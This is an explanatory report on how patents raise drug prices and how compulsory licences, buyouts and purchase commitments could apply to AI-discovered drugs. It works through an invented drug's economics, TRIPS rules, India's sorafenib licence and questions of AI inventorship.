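# Compulsory licensing and patent buyouts for drugs and technologies discovered by AI

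## How do patents affect the price of a new medicine, and which tools can lower it?

A patent is a time-limited right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant patents so that inventors can recover what they spent, and in medicine this usually keeps the price well above the cost of making the drug. Governments and charitable funders have several ways to get such drugs to patients who cannot pay. They can let another company make the drug without the patent holder's consent (a compulsory licence), buy the patent and let anyone use it (a patent buyout), or promise to pay for a drug before anyone has developed it (an advance purchase commitment). A patent holder can also agree to let others make its drug, often only for poorer countries (a voluntary licence).

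Most experience with tools for lowering medicine prices comes from drugs that human researchers found slowly and at great expense. AI systems now help to find drugs and other inventions, which could make discovery cheaper, patents less certain and secrecy more attractive. Whether the same tools would spread the benefits of those discoveries depends first on how a patent affects the price of an ordinary drug.

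### What the patent holder gets, and when

Most countries' patent laws meet a common minimum that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set in 1995 in an agreement on intellectual property called TRIPS. TRIPS requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. Protection must last at least 20 years from the filing date. In return, the inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out.

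The WHO's *Data exclusivity and other "trips-plus" measures* explains that a patent is a negative right, meaning that it lets the owner stop others from selling a drug but doesn't give the owner permission to sell it. A separate agency, working under separate laws, decides whether the drug may go on sale.

Getting that agency's approval takes years. In discovery, researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. Laboratory and animal tests then check basic safety. Trials in people normally follow in three phases: a small one to check safety and dose, a larger one to see whether the drug seems to work in patients, and an even larger one to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator reviews the results, approves or refuses the drug, and continues to watch for safety problems after approval. *The Drug Development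 Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists this monitoring as the last step. The trials usually take several years, whereas the FDA aims to finish its review within ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one.

Companies tend to file for a patent once they have a promising compound, before trials in people, so the 20-year patent term starts long before the first sale. A drug that takes ten years from filing to approval has about ten years of protected sales left, though some countries add back part of the lost time.

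### An invented drug

*Prizes and Patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) sets out the standard case for giving inventors some protection. The first unit of a new good is expensive to produce, while copies are cheap. If anyone may copy the good, competitors will sell it for roughly what it costs to make, and a developer that expects this will not start the research because it cannot recover the money.

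A patent can raise a drug's price and reduce the number of patients who get it. Suppose one million patients a year could use a drug, and the most they would pay for a course of treatment is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. A course costs $100 to make. At any price *p* in that range, 1,000 × (1,000 − *p*) patients buy the drug, and the maker's yearly profit is that number times (*p* − 100). Profit peaks at $550, halfway between the production cost and the most any patient would pay. A company with a patent would charge that price, treat 450,000 people a year and earn $450 on each. If other companies were free to copy the drug, competition would push the price down to $100, and 900,000 people would buy it.

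| Per year | Patent monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a course | $550 | $100 |
| Patients treated | 450,000 | 900,000 |
| Developer's profit | $202.5 million | $0 |
| Patients' benefit beyond what they pay | $101.25 million | $405 million |
| Total benefit | $303.75 million | $405 million |

The difference between the two totals, $101.25 million a year, is the loss that monopoly pricing causes, which economists call a deadweight loss. It comes from the 450,000 patients who value the treatment at more than the $100 it costs to make but less than the $550 price. They value it at $325 on average, so for each patient who goes untreated, an average of $225 in benefit goes to neither the patient nor the company.

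The full social value of the drug, $405 million a year, is also twice the $202.5 million that the patent is worth to its owner. This gap affects which drugs get developed, because a company deciding whether to start research compares the cost with its own expected profit and ignores the rest of the social value. It will therefore pass over some drugs that would have been well worth developing. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) gives the example of the financier Michael Milken, who would presumably have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for an effective prostate cancer drug, but no company can plan its research budget around collecting that money.

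Kremer deliberately makes a cautious assumption that a drug's social value is twice the monopolist's profit. His calculation from American household incomes, assuming that people will pay for drugs in proportion to what they earn, puts social value at 2.7 times the profit of a monopolist who charges everyone the same price. It also puts the lost benefit at a quarter of the sum of profit and patients' benefit, compared with a third for the invented drug. The invented drug's figures are therefore of a reasonable size, but they follow from the assumption that its valuations are evenly spread and are not estimates for real drugs.

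They also measure value by what people can pay, so a dying patient who has only $50 counts for $50. For a drug that treats a deadly disease in poor countries, the $101.25 million would badly understate the harm. Kremer's example was AZT, an early HIV drug that could stop pregnant women from passing the virus to their children, but that women in developing countries could not afford.

### What happened when a real patent ended

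In practice, companies charge different prices in different countries, and recent events in India show how much this can lower prices and what its limits are. Semaglutide is the diabetes and weight-loss drug that the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy. *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) reports that drugs of this class already cost about a tenth as much in India as in the United States before semaglutide's Indian patent expired on 20 March 2026. By June, at least 35 generics (copies by other makers) cost less than 3,000 rupees for a month's four injections, and Novo Nordisk had cut the price of Ozempic to between 5,560 and 10,000 rupees. One of Mohan's interviewees, a mechanic and fuel pump attendant in Mangaluru, was spending about a tenth of his monthly pay on a generic.

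*Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that monthly sales in India rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, though growth slowed sharply after April. Generic makers supplied about 74% of the September units. Monthly spending rose less, from 480 million to 1.13 billion rupees, so average revenue per unit fell by about 38%. This figure is rough because the units mix injections and tablets. In the invented drug's market, a price cut of more than 80% only doubles the number of patients, whereas sales in India almost quadrupled with a much smaller fall. This suggests that many people there could almost afford the old price. Some of the early demand was cosmetic, such as from people who wanted to lose weight before a wedding, and one Mumbai surgeon told the newspaper that such requests have since declined.

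### The reward and its price

None of this shows that semaglutide would have existed without a patent. Chari and colleagues write that a patent must yield monopoly profits over its life that, discounted to the present, at least equal the fixed cost of the innovation. For the hypothetical drug, ten years of monopoly profits discounted at 5% are worth roughly $1.6 billion on the day sales begin. If bringing the drug to market costs more than that, nobody develops it. If it costs much less, the patent lasts longer than necessary, and each extra year loses another $101.25 million of benefit.

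Kremer compares funding research through patents to a tax. The hypothetical drug's price amounts to a 450% tax on a $100 product, paid only by sick people. For real drugs, he estimates the equivalent tax at several thousand percent, and he argues that no sensible government would choose such a tax to raise the same money. Paying inventors out of general taxation would spread the burden and keep the hypothetical drug's price at $100.

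It is hard to know how much to pay. Before the research begins, officials may have little idea what it will cost or what it could be worth. Once the inventor has spent the money, officials may be tempted to pay too little. A patent avoids this problem because the reward depends on sales.

### Three layers of protection

A new drug usually has two kinds of protection besides its patent, so removing the patent does not always lower the price to the cost of production. These protections matter especially for AI discoveries, because a drug with a weak patent, or none, may still have both.

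Data exclusivity is a period during which a regulator may not rely on the original company's trial results to approve a copy of its drug. A generic maker normally shows that its product matches the original and relies on the original trials as proof of safety and efficacy. During the exclusivity period, it must wait or run its own trials. TRIPS requires members to protect undisclosed test data against "unfair commercial use" but doesn't specify for how long. The United States gives five years to new chemical drugs and 12 to biologics, which are made from living cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress*. The Council of the EU announced in *'Pharma package'* (2025) that European Union negotiators had agreed on eight years in December 2025. The period may or may not overlap with a patent, according to the FDA's *How can I better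 understand patents and exclusivity*. The MSF Access Campaign, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that trade agreements with the United States and the European Union spread such rules to other countries, with a "disastrous impact on access to medicines".

The third layer is know-how, the unpublished knowledge of how to make a product well, such as the temperatures, suppliers, cell lines and quality checks that a factory settles on over years. TRIPS protects it as undisclosed information as long as it stays secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to guard it. A patent application describes the invention as it stood around the filing date, so it leaves out much of what the company later learns about large-scale production. This may hardly matter for a simple pill, because a competent chemist can work out a process.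 But the Dutch health organisation Wemos warned during the pandemic, in *Compulsory licensing*, that permission to use the patent is not enough for some other products, because other makers also need the know-how or must spend time and money recreating it.

### The tools, and when each one acts

Cutting the invented drug's price from $550 to $100 is worth $303.75 million a year to patients. Two thirds of that, $202.5 million, is money the developer used to receive. The remaining $101.25 million is new benefit from treating people who previously went without the drug. Every tool is meant to produce this new benefit, and the tools differ mainly in who, if anyone, compensates the developer for the lost $202.5 million.

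Under a compulsory licence, the government allows someone other than the patent holder to make or sell an existing invention without the holder's consent. *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* points out that the holder keeps the patent and has a right to payment. However, the royalty can be far smaller than the profit it replaces, in which case the developer bears most of the cost. A compulsory licence that a government issues for its own non-commercial purposes is called government use. *Data exclusivity exceptions and compulsory licensing to promote generic medicines* describes government use as particularly useful for public purchasing of medicines. The typical user is a ministry of health supplying its own hospitals. TRIPS permits both compulsory licences and government use, on conditions that include adequate payment to the patent holder.

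In a patent buyout, which also comes after the invention, a government or funder buys the patent and lets anyone use it. Competing makers then bring the medicine's price down, and taxpayers or donors pay for the buyout. *The patent buyout price for human papilloma virus (HPV) vaccine* states that the buyout price must make up for all the profit the owner gives up if the incentive to invent is to stay as strong as before. Kremer proposes paying more than that, to bring the reward closer to the invention's social value, and using an auction to find out what the patent is worth.

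Voluntary licensing can happen after a drug is finished, when a company licenses it to generic makers, or before the first trial, when a university writes access terms into its contract with a developer. The patent holder chooses the terms and often limits the licence to named countries, typically ones where it expected to earn little. A patent pool gathers licences from several holders and offers them to many makers. The best known is the Medicines Patent Pool, whose licences are non-exclusive so that several manufacturers can compete, according to *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*.

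In an advance purchase commitment, a funder makes a binding promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, before the product exists or anyone makes it at scale. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a more specific version, open to any supplier that meets a published specification, with a subsidy on each unit and a cap on the later price. Only one or two companies may succeed, and without the cap they could take the subsidy and still charge a monopoly price. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, describe the weak markets that such promises are meant to address. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to it, so its maker sells little of it. Tropical diseases affect millions of people whose health systems cannot afford expensive treatments.

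A patent does little to encourage development of a drug when patients can't pay enough to make it profitable. If a drug had a million patients and none could pay more than $100 for it, no price would yield a profit and no company would develop it. There would then be no drug for a compulsory licence or a buyout to make cheaper, but a large enough purchase commitment could still give a developer a reason to begin.

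## What has AI discovered so far, and who can own it?

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One candidate was under FDA review and at least two more were in phase 3 trials. Governments that want to use compulsory licences or buyouts on AI-discovered drugs are therefore still planning ahead.

It is also hard to say which drugs count as AI-discovered. A company may use AI to find the target, design the molecule, predict how the molecule will behave in the body, or do all three. People usually call a drug or technology AI-discovered if an AI system found most of its target, structure or principle, but there is no agreed threshold.

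### The leading drugs

Rentosertib has the strongest claim to being an AI-discovered drug because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars and stiffens the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Insilico's software linked the disease to a protein called TNIK, and a generative model then proposed compounds that would block it. One of the lead investigators says nobody had connected TNIK with fibrosis before.

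Xu and colleagues published the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. They mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so the result is encouraging but far from proof.

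Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

Zasocitinib is much closer to the market. The Japanese company Takeda has applied to sell it as a daily pill for moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. The rates were about 1% on placebo and 2.9% and 4.3% on apremilast,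 an older pill. Takeda also compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Zasocitinib cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu.

The evidence that zasocitinib works is therefore strong, but the evidence that AI discovered it is weaker. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found the compound by assessing more than 13,000 candidates with machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how molecules will bind to a protein. Biologists already knew which protein to target. In an interview with PharmaVoice, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, declined to call a compound dating from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". Takeda seems more comfortable with the label. One of its executives, speaking to Dermatology Times, credited "the AI design features" for how strongly the drug binds. A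 law that set special access terms for AI-discovered drugs would face this disagreement in its first case, and companies would soon describe their research in whichever way got them better terms.

Other candidates use AI more narrowly. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an asthma antibody now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results likely in late 2028 or early 2029. REC-4881 is an existing Takeda compound made by human chemists. Recursion, another AI drug company, licensed it after its AI suggested using it to treat familial adenomatous polyposis, a condition that fills the bowel with precancerous growths. In an early trial, the drug reduced these growths by a median of 43% over three months.

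Several candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got past phase 1. Recursion had disappointing results with its lead drug, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, and a setback with another for neurofibromatosis type II, which causes tumours on nerves. The company then cut back its projects.

### An enzyme system with two claims to its discovery

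AI has also made discoveries outside medicine, and one of them has caused a dispute over who was first. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Its function was still unknown in early October.

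Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

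Finding the system first would not be enough for a patent. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring DNA sequence, so a US patent would have to cover something more, such as an engineered version or a method of using it. A patent also needs a practical use, which is hard to state for a system whose function is unknown. Anthropic's account of the discovery creates another difficulty, because the result is more impressive if Claude did more of the work alone, but that also makes it harder to name an inventor.

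### Only a person can be the inventor

Ownership of a patent starts with the inventor. The application must name the people who made the invention, and their rights usually pass to their employer by law or contract. A company cannot acquire rights from an AI system in this way, because the system has none to transfer.

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by applying for patents in several countries on inventions that included a food container, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that most countries refused because an inventor must be a natural person, and that most courts did not consider whether Thaler could have obtained a patent by naming himself as the inventor.

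Companies that use AI to find drugs will almost always name a human as the inventor, so the question for them is whether that person really did the inventing. US courts look for conception, the moment when someone forms "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". For a chemical compound, this means knowing both its structure and a way to make it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *AI Drug Discovery Tests the Limits of Patent Law* (2025). Setting a research goal or confirming that someone else's solution works is not enough.

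A dispute over AZT, an early HIV drug, shows how courts apply this. Government scientists tested the compound for the drug company Burroughs Wellcome and found it active against the virus. Generic makers later argued that these scientists were co-inventors. In 1994 a US appeals court rejected that argument for most of the disputed patents, because the company's staff already had a specific and settled idea of the treatment and the government's tests only confirmed it. By the same reasoning, a chemist who only tests a molecule proposed by an AI system may not have invented it.

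In 2024, the US patent office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It borrowed the courts' test for joint inventors, so examiners had to judge whether the human's contribution was significant enough. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that the test applies only between people and that AI is a tool. Courts have long allowed inventors to "use the services, ideas, and aid of others", and the office now applies the same principle to AI. Examiners no longer compare the human's contribution with the AI's, but a human must still have conceived the invention.

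Goodwin contrasts two cases. In one, a team sets broad constraints and runs the AI system, which produces a structure that later works in the laboratory. A court might find that nobody on the team conceived the compound, which would make the patent invalid. In the other, scientists refine the constraints over many runs, reject some outputs for biological reasons and end with a structure whose binding and synthesis they understand. Their claim to be the inventors is much stronger, particularly if they kept records of each decision. No court has yet decided where the line between these cases falls.

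Europe also requires a human inventor but checks less at the application stage. The European Patent Office checks that the application names a natural person, but not that this person made the invention. Anyone who disputes the claim must go elsewhere, typically to a national court. In Britain, the Patents Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser", and the UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023 because a machine cannot be an inventor. The court did not have to decide whether a person who used AI could be the inventor, but it remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had named himself and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. That is close to the current American position.

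In most countries, applicants don't have to disclose how they made an invention, so a patent office will rarely learn that an AI system did most of the work. The issue will tend to come up years later, when a competitor challenges the patent in court. A generic maker that wants to copy a profitable drug has a strong incentive to ask for the laboratory records. Goodwin expects the first lawsuits over AI-generated drugs by about 2027 or 2028.

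### AI can also make an invention obvious

A patent that names the right inventor is still invalid if the invention would have been obvious, when the application was filed, to a person with ordinary skill in the field who knew everything already public. This imaginary person is competent but not inventive. The term for this requirement in TRIPS is "inventive step."

One way AI can make the obviousness test harder to pass is by raising the level of ordinary skill. If every medicinal chemist has software that takes a protein and returns a list of compounds likely to block it, a compound near the top of the list starts to look routine. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott went further in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), arguing that once inventive machines become the standard way of doing research, courts should judge obviousness by what such a machine would find obvious. That might leave few inventions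 patentable, because a capable enough machine would find a great deal obvious.

Publishing AI output can also block later patents. An AI system can produce millions of chemical structures, and anyone can put them online. A company that later develops one of them may be unable to patent it because it is no longer new, or because it differs only slightly from something already public. A bare list of structures may not be enough to block a patent on a compound, because the publication normally has to teach a skilled person how to make it.

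Most AI-discovered drugs will probably pass the obviousness test for now. US patent law says that "patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made", so a discovery doesn't become obvious just because a machine made it quickly. Courts also find a compound obvious only if a skilled chemist would have had a reason to make it and a reasonable expectation that it would work. Small changes to a molecule often have unpredictable effects, and while that remains true, chemists can honestly say they did not expect success. Courts judge obviousness as of the filing date, so they would judge rentosertib by the tools chemists had when Insilico filed, which were much weaker than today's. The risk is greatest for compounds in future patent applications.

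If a court struck down the invented drug's patent, the price might not fall from $550 to $100 at once, because the drug could still have data exclusivity. If that lasted five years and no rival was willing to repeat the trials, the developer could keep charging $550 throughout. At a 5% discount rate, the profits from those five years would be worth about $880 million on the day sales begin, compared with $1.6 billion for ten years under a patent. A compulsory patent licence could not lower this price, because there would be no valid patent to license.

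Doubts about patents may also lead companies to keep more of their discoveries secret. Secrecy is less practical for a pill, whose structure a competitor can analyse, than for a manufacturing process.

### What AI drug companies have patented

In *What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal* (*Science*, 2025), Janet Freilich and Arti Rai made the first detailed comparison of AI companies' drug patents with those of other companies. They worry that AI companies patent too early, before anyone knows whether a molecule is any good. Because a patent need not mention AI, they could not search for AI-discovered drugs directly. Instead, they started with more than 100 companies that market themselves as AI drug developers and found 77 granted patents on compounds. They matched each one with a small-molecule patent from a company outside this group, chosen at random from those with the same law firm,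 an owner of similar size and a filing date within two years. *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, a critical reply on the patent-law blog IPKat, gives their main results.

| What the patents disclosed | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any test in living animals | 23% of patents | 47% of patents |
| Compounds tested in animals, average per patent | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Share of the listed compounds tested in animals | 3.0% | 6.4% |
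| Any test of how the body handles the drug, or of its toxicity | 12% of patents | 26% of patents |
| A specific formulation | 1% of patents | 14% of patents |

Freilich and Rai fear that these patents will leave useful molecules undeveloped, because other companies will avoid a compound that someone else has patented. The AI company may be unable to develop it alone, and larger drug companies usually want more test results before licensing it. They propose stricter requirements for patentability. They also suggest that AI companies should have to disclose their computational tests and results and, when they have no animal data, give other evidence that a compound is viable.

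IPKat accepts the study's numbers but argues that AI companies behave like any other small biotech. Patent law has never required animal tests, and more than half of the ordinary patents in the study had none either. Small biotech companies have long filed early because they need patents to attract investors, whereas large drug companies wait until just before human trials so that less of the 20-year term runs out before the drug is on sale. A company considering a licence also looks at all the data, most of which may never appear in the patent. IPKat adds that leaving out doses and formulations can be clever, since the company can patent them separately later.

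That last argument is only partly convincing, because Freilich and Rai did match the companies by size. But the patent office's size categories are broad, and a young AI company may have little in common with an older firm in the same category. IPKat's stronger objection is that the study measured what companies disclosed, not what they had tested. Freilich and Rai concede that the data do not show that AI companies file earlier. They also could not tell how much AI the other companies were using.

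IPKat argues less persuasively that AI companies would not pay for patents on drugs they do not mean to develop. A company can intend to develop a drug and then run out of money or change its plans, as Recursion did when it cut projects. The harm may also outlast the patent, because once a patent application has made a compound public, nobody else can get a new 20-year patent on the compound itself. A later developer would have a shorter period of protection or would have to rely on narrower patents and data exclusivity. To show that AI companies leave patented compounds undeveloped more often, someone would have to follow the 77 patents and count how many of the compounds reach human trials, compared with the matched group.

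### Who claims the income

So far, most of the money from these discoveries has gone to the companies that find the drugs and those that test and sell them. Nimbus sold zasocitinib to Takeda in late 2022 for $4 billion upfront and up to $2 billion more if the drug meets certain milestones, according to Timmerman Report's *Computation, Chemistry & Culture For Drug Discovery* (2026). Takeda forecasts peak yearly sales of $3 billion to $6 billion. Other drug companies partner with AI biotechs earlier. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) lists several such deals from October, the largest of which is a $1.5 billion partnership between AstraZeneca and the AI company insitro.

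The companies that build general-purpose AI models have begun to ask for a share as well. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, talked at Davos about "value sharing", and The Information reported her suggestion that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology. This would be a stake in the profits, unlike the licences that let generic makers copy a drug. On 3 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

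*Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the proposal to giving Stephen King free word-processing software in exchange for a cut of his next book. It argues that AI-designed drugs do better than others in phase 1 but are no more likely to win approval, because the bottleneck is in the trials. The usual success rates support this: about 70% of all drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25% to 30% through phase 3, so roughly 6% of those that enter trials pass all three. If AI made every drug pass phase 1 and changed nothing else, that figure would rise only to between 8% and 10%. A drug company would gain far more from a system that could predict which drugs will work in patients, and might well agree to pay a royalty for it.

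Altman answers that scientific discovery with AI may need so much capital that OpenAI would act as an investor. Funding the research would justify a royalty better than supplying the software does, because investors in risky research normally get a share of the proceeds.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a royalty contract with a drug company since then. It has moved towards the part of the process that Albergotti called the bottleneck. In October 2026 it bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI agents help drug companies manage development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI said it would combine the startup's technology with Rosalind, its models and tools for life-science research.

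A royalty would affect patients less than the monopoly price does. If an AI company took 5% of the invented drug's sales, it would collect about $12.4 million a year. The developer would treat the royalty as a small extra cost and raise its price from $550 to about $553, so about 2,600 fewer people would buy the drug. But the royalty would give the AI company a reason to defend the high price, and a government that wanted to buy the patent or pay for a compulsory licence could face one more party asking for compensation.

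## How does a compulsory licence work in law?

Compulsory licences come from national law. TRIPS does not oblige any country to grant them, but its Article 31 sets conditions that a WTO member's licences must meet. The article doesn't list the permitted reasons, so a country may grant a licence because a drug costs too much, because the owner supplies too little of it, or on some other ground in its own law. A country can grant a licence without an emergency, though an emergency removes one of the steps.

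### The conditions in Article 31

Under the WTO's text, a government must consider each licence "on its individual merits", so it cannot license every patented cancer drug in a single order.

The company that wants the licence must normally have asked the patent holder for permission on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get it within a reasonable time. TRIPS does not define a reasonable time. A government may skip this step in a national emergency or other extremely urgent situation, for its own non-commercial use, or to correct conduct a court or agency has found anti-competitive. In an emergency, it must still notify the patent holder as soon as practicable. For non-commercial use, it must do so promptly if it knows a valid patent is involved.

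A compulsory licence's scope and duration are limited to what its purpose requires. The authorities must be able to end it once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return, but they must protect the licensee's legitimate interests. Without that protection, few generic manufacturers would build a production line for a drug, because the patent owner might get the licence cancelled a year later.

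The licence is also non-exclusive, so the patent holder can keep selling the drug and the government can license other makers. A licensee can transfer its licence only together with the part of its business that uses it. The licensee must produce "predominantly" for the domestic market, which is a problem for countries without drug factories.

Finally, the patent holder must receive "adequate remuneration" that takes into account the economic value of the licence. A court or another independent higher authority must be able to review both the licence and the payment. Article 31 doesn't require production to wait for the outcome of a review.

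### What the Doha Declaration settled

Several of these terms are vague, and in the 1990s governments and drug companies disagreed about how much freedom the terms allowed. After a long campaign over HIV drugs, trade ministers agreed in the WTO's *Doha Declaration* (2001) that members may choose the grounds on which they grant compulsory licences. Each member may also decide what counts as a national emergency. The ministers named HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as diseases that can amount to one, so an emergency can last for decades.

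The ministers also confirmed that each country may set its own rules on parallel imports, in which a trader buys a company's own product in a country where it is cheap and resells it in another without the company's consent. They left the problem of countries without drug factories to later negotiations.

Most of what the declaration says was already in TRIPS, and Correa and Ido (2021) regard its reaffirmation of existing rights as its main contribution. The declaration still helped in practice, because a health minister threatened with trade sanctions could now cite a text that every WTO member had accepted.

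### India's licence for sorafenib

India granted its first compulsory licence for a medicine in 2012, to the generic maker Natco. The drug was sorafenib, which the German company Bayer sold as Nexavar for advanced liver and kidney cancer. Bayer charged 280,428 rupees for a month's treatment, roughly $5,600 at the time.

Natco asked Bayer for a voluntary licence in December 2010, and Bayer refused. Indian law lets anyone apply for a compulsory licence once three years have passed since the patent's grant, and Natco did so in July 2011. An applicant must prove one of three grounds: the patent holder isn't meeting the public's reasonable requirements, the product isn't available at a reasonably affordable price, or the patent holder isn't "working" the invention in India.

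The Controller of Patents found for Natco on all three grounds in March 2012. Bayer was supplying only about 2% of the patients who could have used the drug. It argued that another Indian company, Cipla, was already selling a cheaper version, but the Controller disregarded this because Bayer was suing Cipla to stop those sales. On price, Bayer wanted the Controller to consider its research costs, but he looked at what the public could afford. On the third ground, he held that working the invention meant making the drug in India, and Bayer only imported it.

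The third finding was the most doubtful, since TRIPS forbids discrimination in patent rights based on whether products are imported or made locally. An appeal board later held that importing could sometimes count as working a patent. It upheld the licence anyway, because the other two grounds were enough.

The licence let Natco make and sell sorafenib for the two cancers until the patent expired. Natco had to make the drug itself, charge no more than 8,880 rupees a month (about 97% less than Bayer charged), and treat at least 600 poor patients a year for free. The Controller set the royalty at 6% of net sales, and the appeal board raised it to 7% in 2013. At that rate and the maximum price, Bayer received about 620 rupees for each month of treatment Natco sold. The Bombay High Court upheld the licence in July 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Bayer's appeal that December, four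 years after Natco's first request. Natco was selling its version for most of that time, so the appeals prolonged the legal uncertainty but did little to delay treatment.

### How much the patent holder receives

The Controller took his 6% royalty from a 2001 United Nations Development Programme recommendation of 4% of the generic price, adjusted up or down by as much as two percentage points. This is easy to calculate, but it ties the payment to the cost of making the drug, so the inventor of a cheap pill that saves lives can earn less than the inventor of an expensive one that does little.

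Canada also bases the royalty on the generic price when it licenses drugs for export, but it varies the rate with the importing country's rank in the UN's Human Development Index, from nearly 4% for the most developed countries to a few hundredths of a percent for the least developed.

In guidelines that the World Health Organization and the UN Development Programme published in 2005, James Love proposed basing the royalty on the originator's price in rich countries, which links it to what the drug is worth to patients. His method takes 4% of that price and scales it down in proportion to a country's income, so poorer countries pay less.

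These rules give widely different results for the invented drug. It costs $100 to make, and its owner charges $550 and earns $202.5 million a year. The table assumes that generic makers add the royalty to their $100 price and, for Love's method, that the country is rich enough to pay the full rate.

| Royalty rule | Royalty per course | Price of a course | Patients treated per year | Patent holder's yearly royalty |
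|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of the generic price | $4 | $104 | 896,000 | $3.6 million |
| 7% of the generic price, as for sorafenib | $7 | $107 | 893,000 | $6.3 million |
| 4% of the originator's price | $22 | $122 | 878,000 | $19.3 million |
| Enough to replace the monopoly profit | $450 | $550 | 450,000 | $202.5 million |

Under the 4% rule, the patent holder receives less than 2% of what it earned before. To make up the whole loss of $202.5 million, patients would have to pay a royalty of $450 a course, which would put the price back to $550 and undo the licence. A government that wants both the low price and full compensation has to pay most of the compensation out of taxes, which makes the licence much like a patent buyout.

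TRIPS doesn't settle which of these rules is right. The "economic value" of a licence could mean the licensee's modest sales or the patent holder's lost profit, and the second reading would make almost any licence unaffordable.

### Licences for export

The domestic-supply rule causes little trouble for India, which has a large generic industry. But a country with no drug factories could issue a compulsory licence for a patented medicine and still have nobody to make it, because a generic maker abroad might need its own licence, which it could not use mainly for export.

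WTO members agreed on a waiver in 2003, and in 2017 it became Article 31bis, the only amendment to TRIPS. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also show that it cannot make enough itself. If the drug is patented there, the importing country must also issue a compulsory licence, though least developed countries can use their exemption from patent rules instead. The exporting country then licenses a maker to produce only that quantity and export all of it. The maker must label the drug distinctively, using special packaging, colouring or shaping where practicable, and post details of the shipment online before it leaves. The exporting country must ensure that the patent holder is paid, and the importing country does not have to pay again for the same drugs.

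Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found only five uses or attempted uses of the system from 2001 to 2024. Two were the Canadian and Bolivian sides of one attempt to supply a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Just one of the five led to a licence, for a Canadian shipment to Rwanda of a pill combining three HIV drugs, and it took nearly four years.

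The Canadian generic maker Apotex first had to develop the pill, get it through Canada's drug regulator and find a country willing to be named as the buyer. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007, and Canada granted the licence that September. Rwanda then held a tender, and the first shipment left a year later. The WTO formalities were therefore among the faster steps, and most of the delay came from Canadian requirements and the ordinary work of developing, approving and selling a drug. Apotex later said it would not go through the process again unless Canada simplified the law.

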